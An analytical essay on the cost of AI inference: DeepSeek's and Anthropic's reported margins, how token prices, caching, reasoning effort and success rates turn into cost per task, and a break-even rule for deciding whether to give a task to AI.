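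DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. DeepSeek called the 545% a profit margin, but it is a markup on cost. The gross margin, which divides the same profit by revenue, is 84.5%. Only the 84.5% can be compared with other companies' gross margins.

DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was substantially lower because it charged much less for its other model, V3, than for R1, cut prices at night, and let people use its website and app for free. It didn't publish the amount. Collecting 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the $87,072 chip cost. DeepSeek could therefore have given away more than four fifths of its tokens and still covered that cost if it had sold the rest at R1 rates.

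The $87,072 leaves out training, research and staff. It also leaves out most idle time, because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night and counted only the hours they spent serving. Paying around the clock for all 278 servers used at the peak would have cost $106,752 and lowered the theoretical gross margin to 81%.

These figures can test Erdil's hardware model. A DeepSeek server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second or 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's input needed 95 servers and its output needed 131, and the total matches the reported average. Input, including cached tokens, therefore cost about 6 cents per million tokens, and output cost about 30 cents per million.

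Erdil's fuller model gave $1.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, nearly four times as much. But it assumed that each user gets 116 tokens per second, while DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22. Faster generation costs more per token, so the two figures are compatible. The arithmetic floor of 2 cents, however, was too low by a factor of 15.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's accounts allow a check at a much larger scale. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue is about $205 million a year, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter figures.

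The relevant cost in Anthropic's accounts is "compute and infrastructure". *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives this expense for the third quarter and for the first nine months of 2025 and 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives it for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the expense rose 64% from the first quarter to the second, so the first-half total can be divided between the two quarters.

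| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue / expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

The last two ratios agree with Sacra's. Sacra warns that the expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin.

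Outsiders also can't divide the expense by the number of tokens. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, point out that Anthropic doesn't report token volumes, revenue per token or cost per token. It also doesn't disclose its utilisation, the share of its contracted capacity already in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require such figures, much as oil producers have to report output, average price and average cost per barrel. They also want a common definition of a token, so that investors can compare companies.

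**Short-term compute.** Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so its costs are largely fixed in the short term. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% as customers used capacity that Anthropic had already ordered. In the third, Anthropic needed more than it had ordered. The company said it spent $5.0 billion on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

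Anthropic didn't put a number on "significantly", but if short-term capacity cost 50% more than multi-year capacity, that would explain almost all of the fall in the ratio. Without that premium, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion and the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, so the price cuts explain about a sixth of the fall.

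The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the cost of a token. Anthropic is starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants spread the cost of such leases over several years, while Anthropic records cloud services as an expense when the capacity becomes available.

### How the margin depends on the serving share

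If serving accounts for a share s of the expense, then:

serving margin = 1 − s × expense / revenue

| Period | s = 30% | s = 50% | s = 70% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 48% | 14% | −20% | −72% |
| First quarter 2026 | 78% | 64% | 50% | 28% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 86% | 76% | 66% | 52% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 83% | 71% | 59% | 42% |

Anthropic may or may not have sold tokens at a loss in 2025, depending on how much of its computing expense went to serving them. At 30%, it kept nearly half its revenue, and at 70%, it lost 20 cents on each dollar of revenue. In 2026 its margin is positive in every quarter, even if all the computing expense went to serving.

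Subscriptions don't change this result. Sacra puts metered revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $26.3 billion and subscription revenue at $6.9 billion. Even if the whole $18.8 billion expense came from serving metered customers, the margin on metered sales would be 28%.

For a given total serving cost, the more Anthropic spends on subscribers, the less it spends on metered customers. Heavily subsidised plans therefore imply a higher margin on metered tokens rather than a loss. Suppose serving took half the expense, or $9.4 billion, and subscribers cost exactly what they paid. Metered customers would then have cost $2.5 billion, a margin of 90%.

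These margins account only for computing costs. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays them. The margins are also averages, so a company could still be losing money on one model or one heavily discounted customer.

SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. At that margin, serving would have taken 31% of the second quarter's compute and infrastructure expense. This is possible for a company that trains as much as Anthropic does, but the totals alone would fit 66% just as well.

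Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That now looks too low if computing is the only cost counted, because subtracting the entire computing expense from revenue leaves a margin of 52%.

SemiAnalysis also gives an incremental margin of nearly 90%, meaning that Anthropic keeps almost 90 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving it. The share is much lower after all computing expenses. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and total computing expense by $2.2 billion, leaving 68% of the added revenue. From the second quarter to the third, only 20% was left. Some of the new computing was probably for training, and some was expensive short-term capacity. SemiAnalysis gave its figure six days before Anthropic released the third-quarter results, and I would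 not use 90% to predict the effect of further growth.

### From the margin to a cost per token

The final step is to turn these margins into a cost per token. If the serving share was 30% to 70%, serving took 17% to 41% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, cost $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. With the AgentX token mix from the Kimi K3 estimate, the price averages $0.62 to $1.01 per million tokens. Multiplying the lower price by the lower share and the higher price by the higher share gives a serving cost of $0.11 to $0.41 per million tokens.

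The $0.25 estimate for Kimi K3 is near the middle of that range. This is a weak test, because it compares different models and assumes that customers paid list price and that Opus 5 earned Anthropic's average margin. Still, if the hardware method had produced $0.02 or $2 for a large model, the accounts would have been a good reason to look for a mistake.

A second test compares revenue and cost per megawatt of computing capacity. According to 许's report, Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity has risen from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. If the revenue figure is also annual, computing costs about 14% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 86%.

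This margin is close to SemiAnalysis's 85%, but it depends on what a megawatt costs Anthropic. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the margin would be 78%. 许 also mentions a recent contract with the cloud company Nscale at about $100 billion per gigawatt. If the contract runs five years, which is a guess, that is about $20 million per megawatt per year, and the margin falls to 67%. With last year's revenue of $16 million per megawatt, the margin would be 47% at Epoch AI's cost, and Anthropic would lose money at Nscale's.

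The estimates for 2026 based on hardware roughly agree with those based on company accounts. Both suggest that a large seller spends well under half its revenue on serving.

### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI applied for a stock-market listing on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook. 许 relays a comparison of OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion with its annualised revenue of $20 billion, a ratio of 70 to 1. The revenue figure is old, and the commitments are not the costs OpenAI incurred while earning that revenue, so the comparison can't give a serving margin.

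Muppidi reports in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic each had lower gross margins than they had projected (*Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*). A company can miss its forecast and still make a gross profit, as it would if it expected a 70% margin and got 60%.

Anthropic's margin is a poor guide to OpenAI's because OpenAI has many more free users. Sacra estimates that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose a company earns a 75% margin on the tokens it sells, but also generates one free token, at the same cost, for every token it sells. For each $100 of revenue, it spends $25 on paying customers and $25 on free users, so its overall margin is 50%. If it generates three free tokens for every paid one, its overall margin is zero, even though it still earns 75% on the tokens it sells.

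DeepSeek's theoretical margin has the same problem, and most figures for other Chinese developers are even less informative. Stewart's estimate for six of them, for example, covers only revenue. The listed developers publish accounts, but readers should check whether the cost of sales includes serving free users. Some companies count that cost as marketing, which raises their reported gross margin without reducing the cost of generating a token.

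### The dispute over selling at a loss

People who think AI companies sell tokens at a loss point to the companies' overall losses, their huge commitments and the generous subscription plans. People who disagree point to the margin on metered sales. Anthropic's third quarter contains evidence for both views:

| Costs included | Total cost | Revenue minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, at 30% to 70% of the computing expense | $3.0–6.9 billion | $10.1–14.0 billion |
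| All compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion |
| All operating costs except a donation charge | $15.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All operating costs | $17.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Everything, including changes in the value of financing | $40.2 billion | −$23.3 billion |

The bottom row reflects how Anthropic borrowed money, not what its tokens cost to generate. The company had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose, it owed those investors more valuable shares, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the first half's $80 billion loss for this reason and calls the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

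The operating loss is more relevant, but it includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter, as it did in the second.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a token's price has to cover training. If serving took half the computing expense, each dollar of third-quarter revenue covered 29 cents of serving, 29 cents of other computing (mainly training and research), and 33 cents of staff and other costs, leaving 8 cents before the donation charge.

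I think the skeptics are right to include training costs when the question is whether prices can last, because models become outdated so quickly. 许 quotes an analyst at SemiAnalysis who says that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Training is an investment made once per model, but a company that has to replace its models every few months to keep its customers must eventually pay for training out of sales.

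But deducting all of this year's training bill from this year's token revenue makes the current models look less profitable than they are. Much of the bill pays for models that will earn money later, and when spending grows as fast as Anthropic's, those models cost more than the ones now on sale. A better test would compare each model's lifetime revenue with the cost of training and serving it, but Anthropic's totals are not enough to do this.

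**Commitments.** A commitment to buy computing in 2030 affects whether the company can afford to keep its current prices, but it doesn't add to the cost of a token sold today. Reported totals depend on the date and on which contracts are included. For the October filing, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion, while Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. The total in the November amendment is $895.4 billion.

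Anthropic's computing payments over the next year matter more than its total commitments. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, and estimates the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. If those payments are treated as the year's computing expense, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion to keep its ratio of revenue to computing expense at the third quarter's 1.72. If revenue stayed at $80 billion, the ratio would fall to 1.15, and staff and other costs would push the company into a loss.

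Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute commitments would remain. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks demand for Anthropic's coding tools may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for that compute.

Anthropic has some protection, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. 许 also reports that some of the short-term contracts commit Anthropic for only 90 days.

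A slump in demand might not lead to higher prices. A company with fixed commitments and idle chips can generate more tokens at very low marginal cost, so it would have good reason to cut prices to fill those chips, even while reporting large losses. Prices are more likely to rise when capacity is scarce, as it was in the third quarter, or when investors stop paying for free use and flat-rate plans.

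Anthropic's revenue in 2026 exceeded its entire computing bill, including training, which is strong evidence that it does not sell metered tokens below the cost of computing. Whether OpenAI's metered tokens also cover that cost depends on how much of its computing goes to free users. It is still unclear whether any of these companies can recover the full cost of a model before a better one replaces it.

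## Turning a token price into the cost of a finished task

The cost of a finished task depends on the price of tokens, how many tokens each attempt takes, and how often the result is usable. The cost of one attempt is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind, added up across kinds. Dividing that cost by the share of attempts that give a usable result gives the cost per finished task.

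### Why a cheaper token can make a more expensive task

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the leading models on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge, and calculated each model's cost per task. The table compares the October 2026 results with list prices per million tokens.

| Model and effort setting | Input | Cached input | Output | Score | Cost per task |
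|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 charges 40% of Astra's rate for fresh input and output and 20% of its rate for cached input, but a task cost 61% more on Opus than on Astra, for a score one point higher. If the two models used the same mix of tokens, Opus must have used four to eight times as many as Astra. The comparison with Sol is more precise because every Opus rate is exactly twice Sol's. A task cost 7.9 times as much on Opus as on Sol, so Opus used about four times as many tokens.

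The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, matters as much as the choice of model. At about a dollar per task, Sol at maximum effort scores far higher than Opus at low effort, although Opus scores higher when both run at maximum effort.

The number of tokens also depends on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding-agent tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. On the Intelligence Index, Astra saved fewer tokens, not enough to offset its higher price.

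Even among small models, the one with the lower list price can cost more per request. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, compared GPT-5-nano with Qwen-3.5-9B. Both cost $0.05 per million input tokens, and Qwen cost less per output token, but its average request cost 29% more. Qwen produced only 10% more output, so it must also have processed more input.

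Reasoning accounts for most of the cost of answering a single question. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across test runs with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next setting above it. If the prompts and visible answers cost the same in both runs, the total cost rose by about 60%. The study finds that spending more on reasoning often brings only small gains in accuracy.

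Usage logs are easy to misread because some include reasoning tokens in the output count and others list them separately. *Switchcraft* reports an average of 272 output tokens per GPT-5-nano request, including 206 reasoning tokens. Adding those 206 to the 272 would count them twice and overstate output by 76%. The logs behind *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, list reasoning tokens separately, since only that reading reproduces the recorded charges for all 106,662 calls. The safest check is to recalculate a few charges from the token counts and compare them with the invoice.

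Costs per task can be compared only within one version of a test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gave Sol's cost as $0.72 per task. A month later the cost was $1.27, even though token prices were the same, because the new version of the test had different tasks.

### How an agent's input grows

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of n steps adds s tokens, the model reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second, and so on:

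total input = s × n(n + 1) / 2

With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the history grows to 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million in total. At Opus 5.5's rates, that costs $10.20 without caching. With caching, the 100,000 tokens read for the first time cost $0.40 and the 2.45 million read from the cache cost $0.49, or about $0.90 in all. Anthropic's charge for writing to the five-minute cache brings this to $0.99. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, output adds $0.50, and the whole run costs $1.49.

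The next table extends the example to shorter and longer runs, including output and cache writes.

| Steps | Input tokens read | Bill without caching | Bill with caching | Cached reads as a share of the cached bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 million | $0.54 | $0.22 | 8% |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $10.70 | $1.49 | 33% |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $41.40 | $3.98 | 50% |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $162.80 | $11.96 | 67% |
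| 400 | 160.4 million | $645.60 | $39.92 | 80% |

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input. A common mistake is to estimate the cost of a long run by scaling up a short one in proportion. Multiplying the ten-step bill by 20 gives an estimate of about $4.40 for a 200-step run that costs $11.96.

A test of long office tasks shows the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 turns per task and used 0.5 billion input tokens, while Claude Opus 5 averaged about 103 turns and used 2.0 billion. The token counts must be for the whole test, since 0.5 billion tokens over 53 turns would be more than 9 million per turn, and Grok can read only 500,000 at once. Opus 5 took 1.9 times as many turns and read four times as many tokens, close to the 3.7 times that the formula predicts.

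The low bill depends on the cache staying intact. If the agent in the example pauses too long before its last step and the cache expires, the server has to process the history again. Writing 100,000 tokens to the cache costs $0.50, while reading them costs $0.02. Changing a line near the start of the prompt also forces the server to reprocess what follows, because the stored keys and values of every later token depend on the text before them.

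### Cached reads as a share of the bill

Woolf starts from the claim that cached reads make up 96% to 99% of coding agents' token spending, and infers that a 75% cut in the cached rate makes a model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. The cached share of spending is easy to calculate for any mix of tokens.

| Token mix and prices | Cached share of tokens | Cached share of bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wickham's coding mix, Kimi K3 | 90% | 24% |
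| 50-step agent, Opus 5.5 | 95% | 33% |
| 160 input tokens per output token, 92% cached, Kimi K3 | 91% | 45% |
| Median AgentX request, 99% cached, Opus 5.5 | 99% | 64% |
| Median AgentX request, 99% cached, Kimi K3 | 99% | 79% |

The last three rows use mixes from AgentX, the benchmark built from recorded coding sessions. None of them reaches 96% of the cost. The agent in the example would need about 2,400 steps and a history of 4.8 million tokens to reach 96% on Opus 5.5.

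Cached reads made up a much smaller share of the cost in one real run. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Bien describes an agent that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Running on Opus 5.5, it made 19 model calls and cost $1.04. Cache writes were half of that, and the 22,856 output tokens cost $0.46, which leaves only about 6% for cached reads. The share would be higher in long coding sessions.

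Changes in cost per task also help test how much of a bill comes from cached reads. Claude Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output rates and cut the rate for cached reads by 75%. Yet *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes a finding by Artificial Analysis that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. If cached reads had been 96% of Fable 5's bill, Fable 5.1 would have had to use 4.3 times as many tokens to cost 20% more, which seems unlikely.

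GPT-6.1 Sol is better evidence for Woolf. Its prices are the same as GPT-6 Sol's, except that the cached rate was halved. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 31% less per task, even though it wrote more output. If both models read the same amount of input, cached reads made up at least 63% of GPT-6 Sol's bill. But GPT-6.1 Sol may also have needed fewer steps.

You can predict what a cut in the cached rate will save by multiplying the cut by the share of your bill that goes to cached tokens. A 75% cut would save 18% on Wickham's mix and 59% on the median AgentX request at Kimi K3's prices.

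### Cost per success

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and reliability in one figure:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that charges $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so a success costs $2. If the model can never do the task, the cost is infinite. To measure the figure for your own work:

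1. Collect a sample of real tasks and decide what counts as an acceptable result.
2. Run each task several times with the same prompt and settings, and record the share of acceptable results.
3. Multiply the average token counts by their rates, and add any fees for searches or other tools.
4. Divide the average cost by the success rate, task by task if the tasks vary much in difficulty.

The model that is cheaper for one kind of task can be more expensive for another. In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, Erol and colleagues found that two-digit addition cost $0.000054 per correct answer on the small GPT-4o mini and $0.019, about 350 times as much, on the reasoning model o1. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1. These costs include paying a human expert wherever that was cheaper than using the model, and the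 expert was needed for far more of the competition problems with GPT-4o mini than with o1.

The formula is valid only if someone recognises each failure and tries again. Otherwise, the buyer pays for one attempt and may use a wrong answer. Erol and colleagues show how misleading the figure can then be. They told a very cheap model to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer takes four guesses on average, which cost about $0.0002. The best real model cost $8.07 per correct answer, again including the expert. Guessing looks cheaper only because the benchmark has an answer key to identify the correct guesses, and a buyer who already had the key wouldn't need the model.

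The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of a company's tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per success, but no number of retries will finish the second half. A benchmark's average would be the same for this model as for one with a 50% chance on every task.

Even when attempts are independent, the number needed to finish a task varies widely around the average. At a success rate of 25%, one task in ten still has no acceptable result after eight attempts. A buyer with a fixed budget per task should therefore set a limit on retries.

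The Intelligence Index score combines pass rates with other measures, including a rating from head-to-head comparisons, so dividing the index's cost per task by the score doesn't give the cost per successful task.

When a task gets only one attempt, the cost of each additional success is more useful than the average cost per success. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, it answered 77.1% of questions correctly and used 8,728 tokens per question. Without reasoning, it answered 53.0% correctly and used 1,943. Reasoning tripled the tokens per correct answer, from about 3,700 to 11,300, and each additional correct answer took about 28,000 extra tokens. Reasoning is worth paying for if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than the price of those extra tokens.

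### Amazon's comparison of Ergo with Opus 5.5

The same reasoning applies to choosing between a cheap model and a better one. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents. Amazon (2026) reports that on a private test of coding tasks from its own businesses, Ergo passed 65.4% and Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. An Ergo attempt cost $1.41 on average. According to Amazon, this was a tenth of the cost of Opus (The Rundown AI, *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026), so an Opus attempt cost about $14.10.

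If someone can recognise failures and retries work, a successful task costs $2.16 on Ergo and $16.53 on Opus. Ergo's lower pass rate reduces its cost advantage from a factor of 10 to 7.7.

If each task gets only one attempt, the cost of a failure decides. Let F be that cost and c the cost of an Opus attempt:

- Opus: c + 0.147F
- Ergo: 0.1c + 0.346F

The two are equal when F = 0.9c / 0.199, or about 4.5c. Opus is better only if a failure costs more than about 4.5 Opus attempts, or about $64.

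This result depends much more on the difference in pass rates than on the difference in price. Even if Ergo were free, the break-even would rise only to 5.0 Opus attempts. The next table therefore includes Amazon's other tests. It assumes that Ergo costs a tenth as much on every test, although Amazon reported that ratio only for the first one.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Failure cost at which Opus pays, in Opus attempts |
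|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line | 46.2% | 65.2% | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, research workflows | 21.3% | 61.2% | 2.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5% | 60.1% | 2.3 |
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2% | 71.3% | Ergo is better and cheaper |

Amazon made Ergo and ran most of these tests, so buyers should check the cost ratio on their own work. Bien ran the podcast agent on both models and paid $1.04 for Opus and $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo, depending on how much Ergo wrote to the cache. Ergo was therefore three to five times cheaper, rather than ten times as in Amazon's test. Ergo's list prices are $1 for input, a quarter of Opus's price, and $3 for output, about a seventh. Those prices alone don't explain a tenfold saving, so Ergo probably also used fewer tokens than Opus in Amazon's test, though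 it used 23% more output tokens in Bien's. With a saving of three to five times and Amazon's pass rates, Opus would be worth its higher price once a failure cost as much as 3.4 to 4.0 attempts.

In Bien's single-run comparison, both models finished the task, but Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo returned 20. Bien concluded that Opus was worth the higher price for this job.

Buyers can also combine the models by trying Ergo on every task first and sending the 34.6% it fails to Opus. The average cost is then $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or $6.29, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. The pass rate would be at least as high as with Opus alone, because Opus still gets every task that Ergo fails. Those tasks are probably harder than average and may cost more to run on Opus. If they cost 50% more, the average rises to $8.73. The plan works only if someone can tell which Ergo results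 are wrong. At the $6.29 average, it saves money as long as checking each result costs less than $7.81.

### Ways to cut the bill

Choosing another model often saves the most. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's token prices are 20% of Astra's for fresh input and output, and 10% for cached input, so the lower prices can explain the whole saving even if Sol uses as many tokens as Astra.

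**Routing.** A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. Wu and Deng cite two early systems. FrugalGPT tries models in sequence, much like the Ergo-then-Opus plan, and RouteLLM learns from data on people's preferences which of two models to use. Choosing in advance avoids paying for a failed first attempt, but the router has to estimate a task's difficulty before any model has tried it. The agents in *Ask Your Advisor* can delay that estimate because they start on a cheap model and consult a stronger one as they work. *Switchcraft* breaks ties between models by their actual cost on real requests instead of their list price, which avoids the mistake with Qwen and GPT-5-nano.

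Teams of agents can use a different model for each role. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) used an automated search to assign models to the roles in a research team. The best mixed teams cost up to 65.8% less than teams that used one model throughout, with equally good results. But the search itself costs money because it has to run many teams on test tasks.

Caching cuts the 50-step agent's bill by 86%, from $10.70 to $1.49. It saves less when a run has few steps. It saves the most when instructions and documents that don't change are at the start of the prompt and new material is added only at the end.

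Some agents shorten their history by replacing old steps with a summary. Suppose the 50-step agent writes a 5,000-token summary halfway through and continues from that. Without caching, its bill falls by 39%, to $6.50. With caching, it falls by only 6%, to $1.40, because rereading the history was already cheap and writing the summary costs 10 cents. Summarizing would save more on longer runs.

Cutting words out of a prompt is riskier. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) tested methods that keep only the tokens that seem most important. Performance dropped sharply on reasoning tasks, and for smaller models the savings were negligible compared with the loss of quality.

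Anthropic offers a 50% discount on batched requests, which are processed with a delay. This works well for jobs such as sorting a large archive of documents, where each request is independent. Agents are a poor fit because each step depends on the result of the one before, so a 50-step run could have to wait 50 times.

**Limits on reasoning.** Erol and colleagues tested TALE-EP, a technique in which a model estimates how many tokens it needs and then tries to stay within that budget. It lowered the cost per success by 66.6% on school mathematics problems and 50% on graduate-level science questions, but by only 0.2% on one set of competition problems. The models they tested had no special training in reasoning, so the savings may differ for current models. *The Reasoning Tax* advises against long reasoning for work such as looking up facts, formatting and short answers.

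Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer is a poor way to save money. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so they lower the cost per success only if they more than triple the success rate. Erol and colleagues found no saving from three or four votes on any of their six test sets. Having a model revise its own answer saved money on two of the six, 6.7% on one and 24.9% on the other.

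### Costs that the token bill leaves out

- The time people spend checking results and correcting them.
- Losses from failures that nobody notices, such as an airline ticket for the wrong day.
- Fees for tools. At $10 per thousand web searches, an agent that runs 40 searches adds $0.40, more than a quarter of the 50-step bill.
- The computers on which an agent runs and tests its code.
- Waiting. Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task in Amazon's test, and Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long, or 50 minutes.
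- Measuring the success rate. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $7,000 at $14.10 per attempt.
- Building the software around the model and keeping its prompts up to date. Bien revises the prompts using two to six suggestions that Opus makes after every run.
- Hosting, for buyers who run an open-weight model themselves. Ergo has no licence fee, but its users still have to pay for chips, including the hours when those chips are idle.

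## Deciding whether a task is worth giving to AI

To decide whether to give a task to AI, a company needs to know what an attempt costs, what a person would cost for the same work, how often the attempt succeeds, and how much time people spend checking the result.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a company tries AI first and has a person do the task by hand whenever the AI result is unusable. Let c be the cost of one AI attempt, r the cost of the human time spent writing the request and checking the result, p the share of attempts that give a usable result, and h the cost of doing the task by hand.

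The company pays c and r every time but pays h only after a failure, so a task costs c + r + (1 − p)h on average. This is less than h when

c + r < p × h

If a task costs $100 to do by hand, an AI attempt costs $2, checking the result costs $20, and half the attempts succeed, then trying AI first and doing the task by hand when it fails costs $72 on average, a saving of $28. The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt plus a check, divided by the cost of doing the task by hand, which is 22% here.

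If attempts are independent, a company that keeps trying until one succeeds pays (c + r)/p per task on average, which is the cost per success including checking. This is below h exactly when the rule holds, so retrying increases the saving when it holds and the loss when it doesn't.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The checker recognises every failure.
- A failed attempt is worthless, and the person starts again from nothing. In practice a person can often repair a draft faster than that. A bad draft can also waste time, and *From Hype to ROI*, a model of costs in security teams, allows for this: *From Hype to ROI* (2026) lets a wrong answer make a task take longer than it would have taken by hand.
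- The time saved has another use. If the employee would otherwise sit idle, h is close to zero, just as a token costs almost nothing on an idle chip.
- The result is worth at least h. If it is worth less, nobody would pay a person to do it, and the value of the result replaces h in the rule.

To measure the four amounts:

1. Time people on a sample of real tasks and multiply by their full hourly cost, including benefits.
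2. Run the AI on the same kind of task and record the whole bill, failures included.
3. Time the people who write the requests and check the results.
4. Count the results that the company actually used.

The most common mistake is to compare c with h directly and leave out r and p. Using a benchmark's pass rate as p is also risky, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average and found that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The time someone must spend supplying that context is part of r.

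### Set-up costs and errors that nobody catches

Building and testing an AI system costs money before it does any useful work. If the set-up costs S and the system handles n tasks in its lifetime, set-up adds S/n to the average cost of each task.

Some errors also get past the checker. Let x be the additional share of finished tasks that contain an undetected error compared with work done by hand, and D the cost of each such error. The fuller rule is

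c + r + S/n + xD < p × h

Here p must be the share of results that the checker accepts, rightly or wrongly, because nobody redoes those tasks. If people make more undetected errors than the AI system does, x is negative, which favours using the system.

The cost of a defect, D, is often hard to estimate, so it can be easier to calculate the value at which the decision would change. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error causes less than 600 minutes of later work.

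Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without the model, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using the model saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. A company that measured only the time spent on the task would have concluded that the model made its consultants 30% more efficient.

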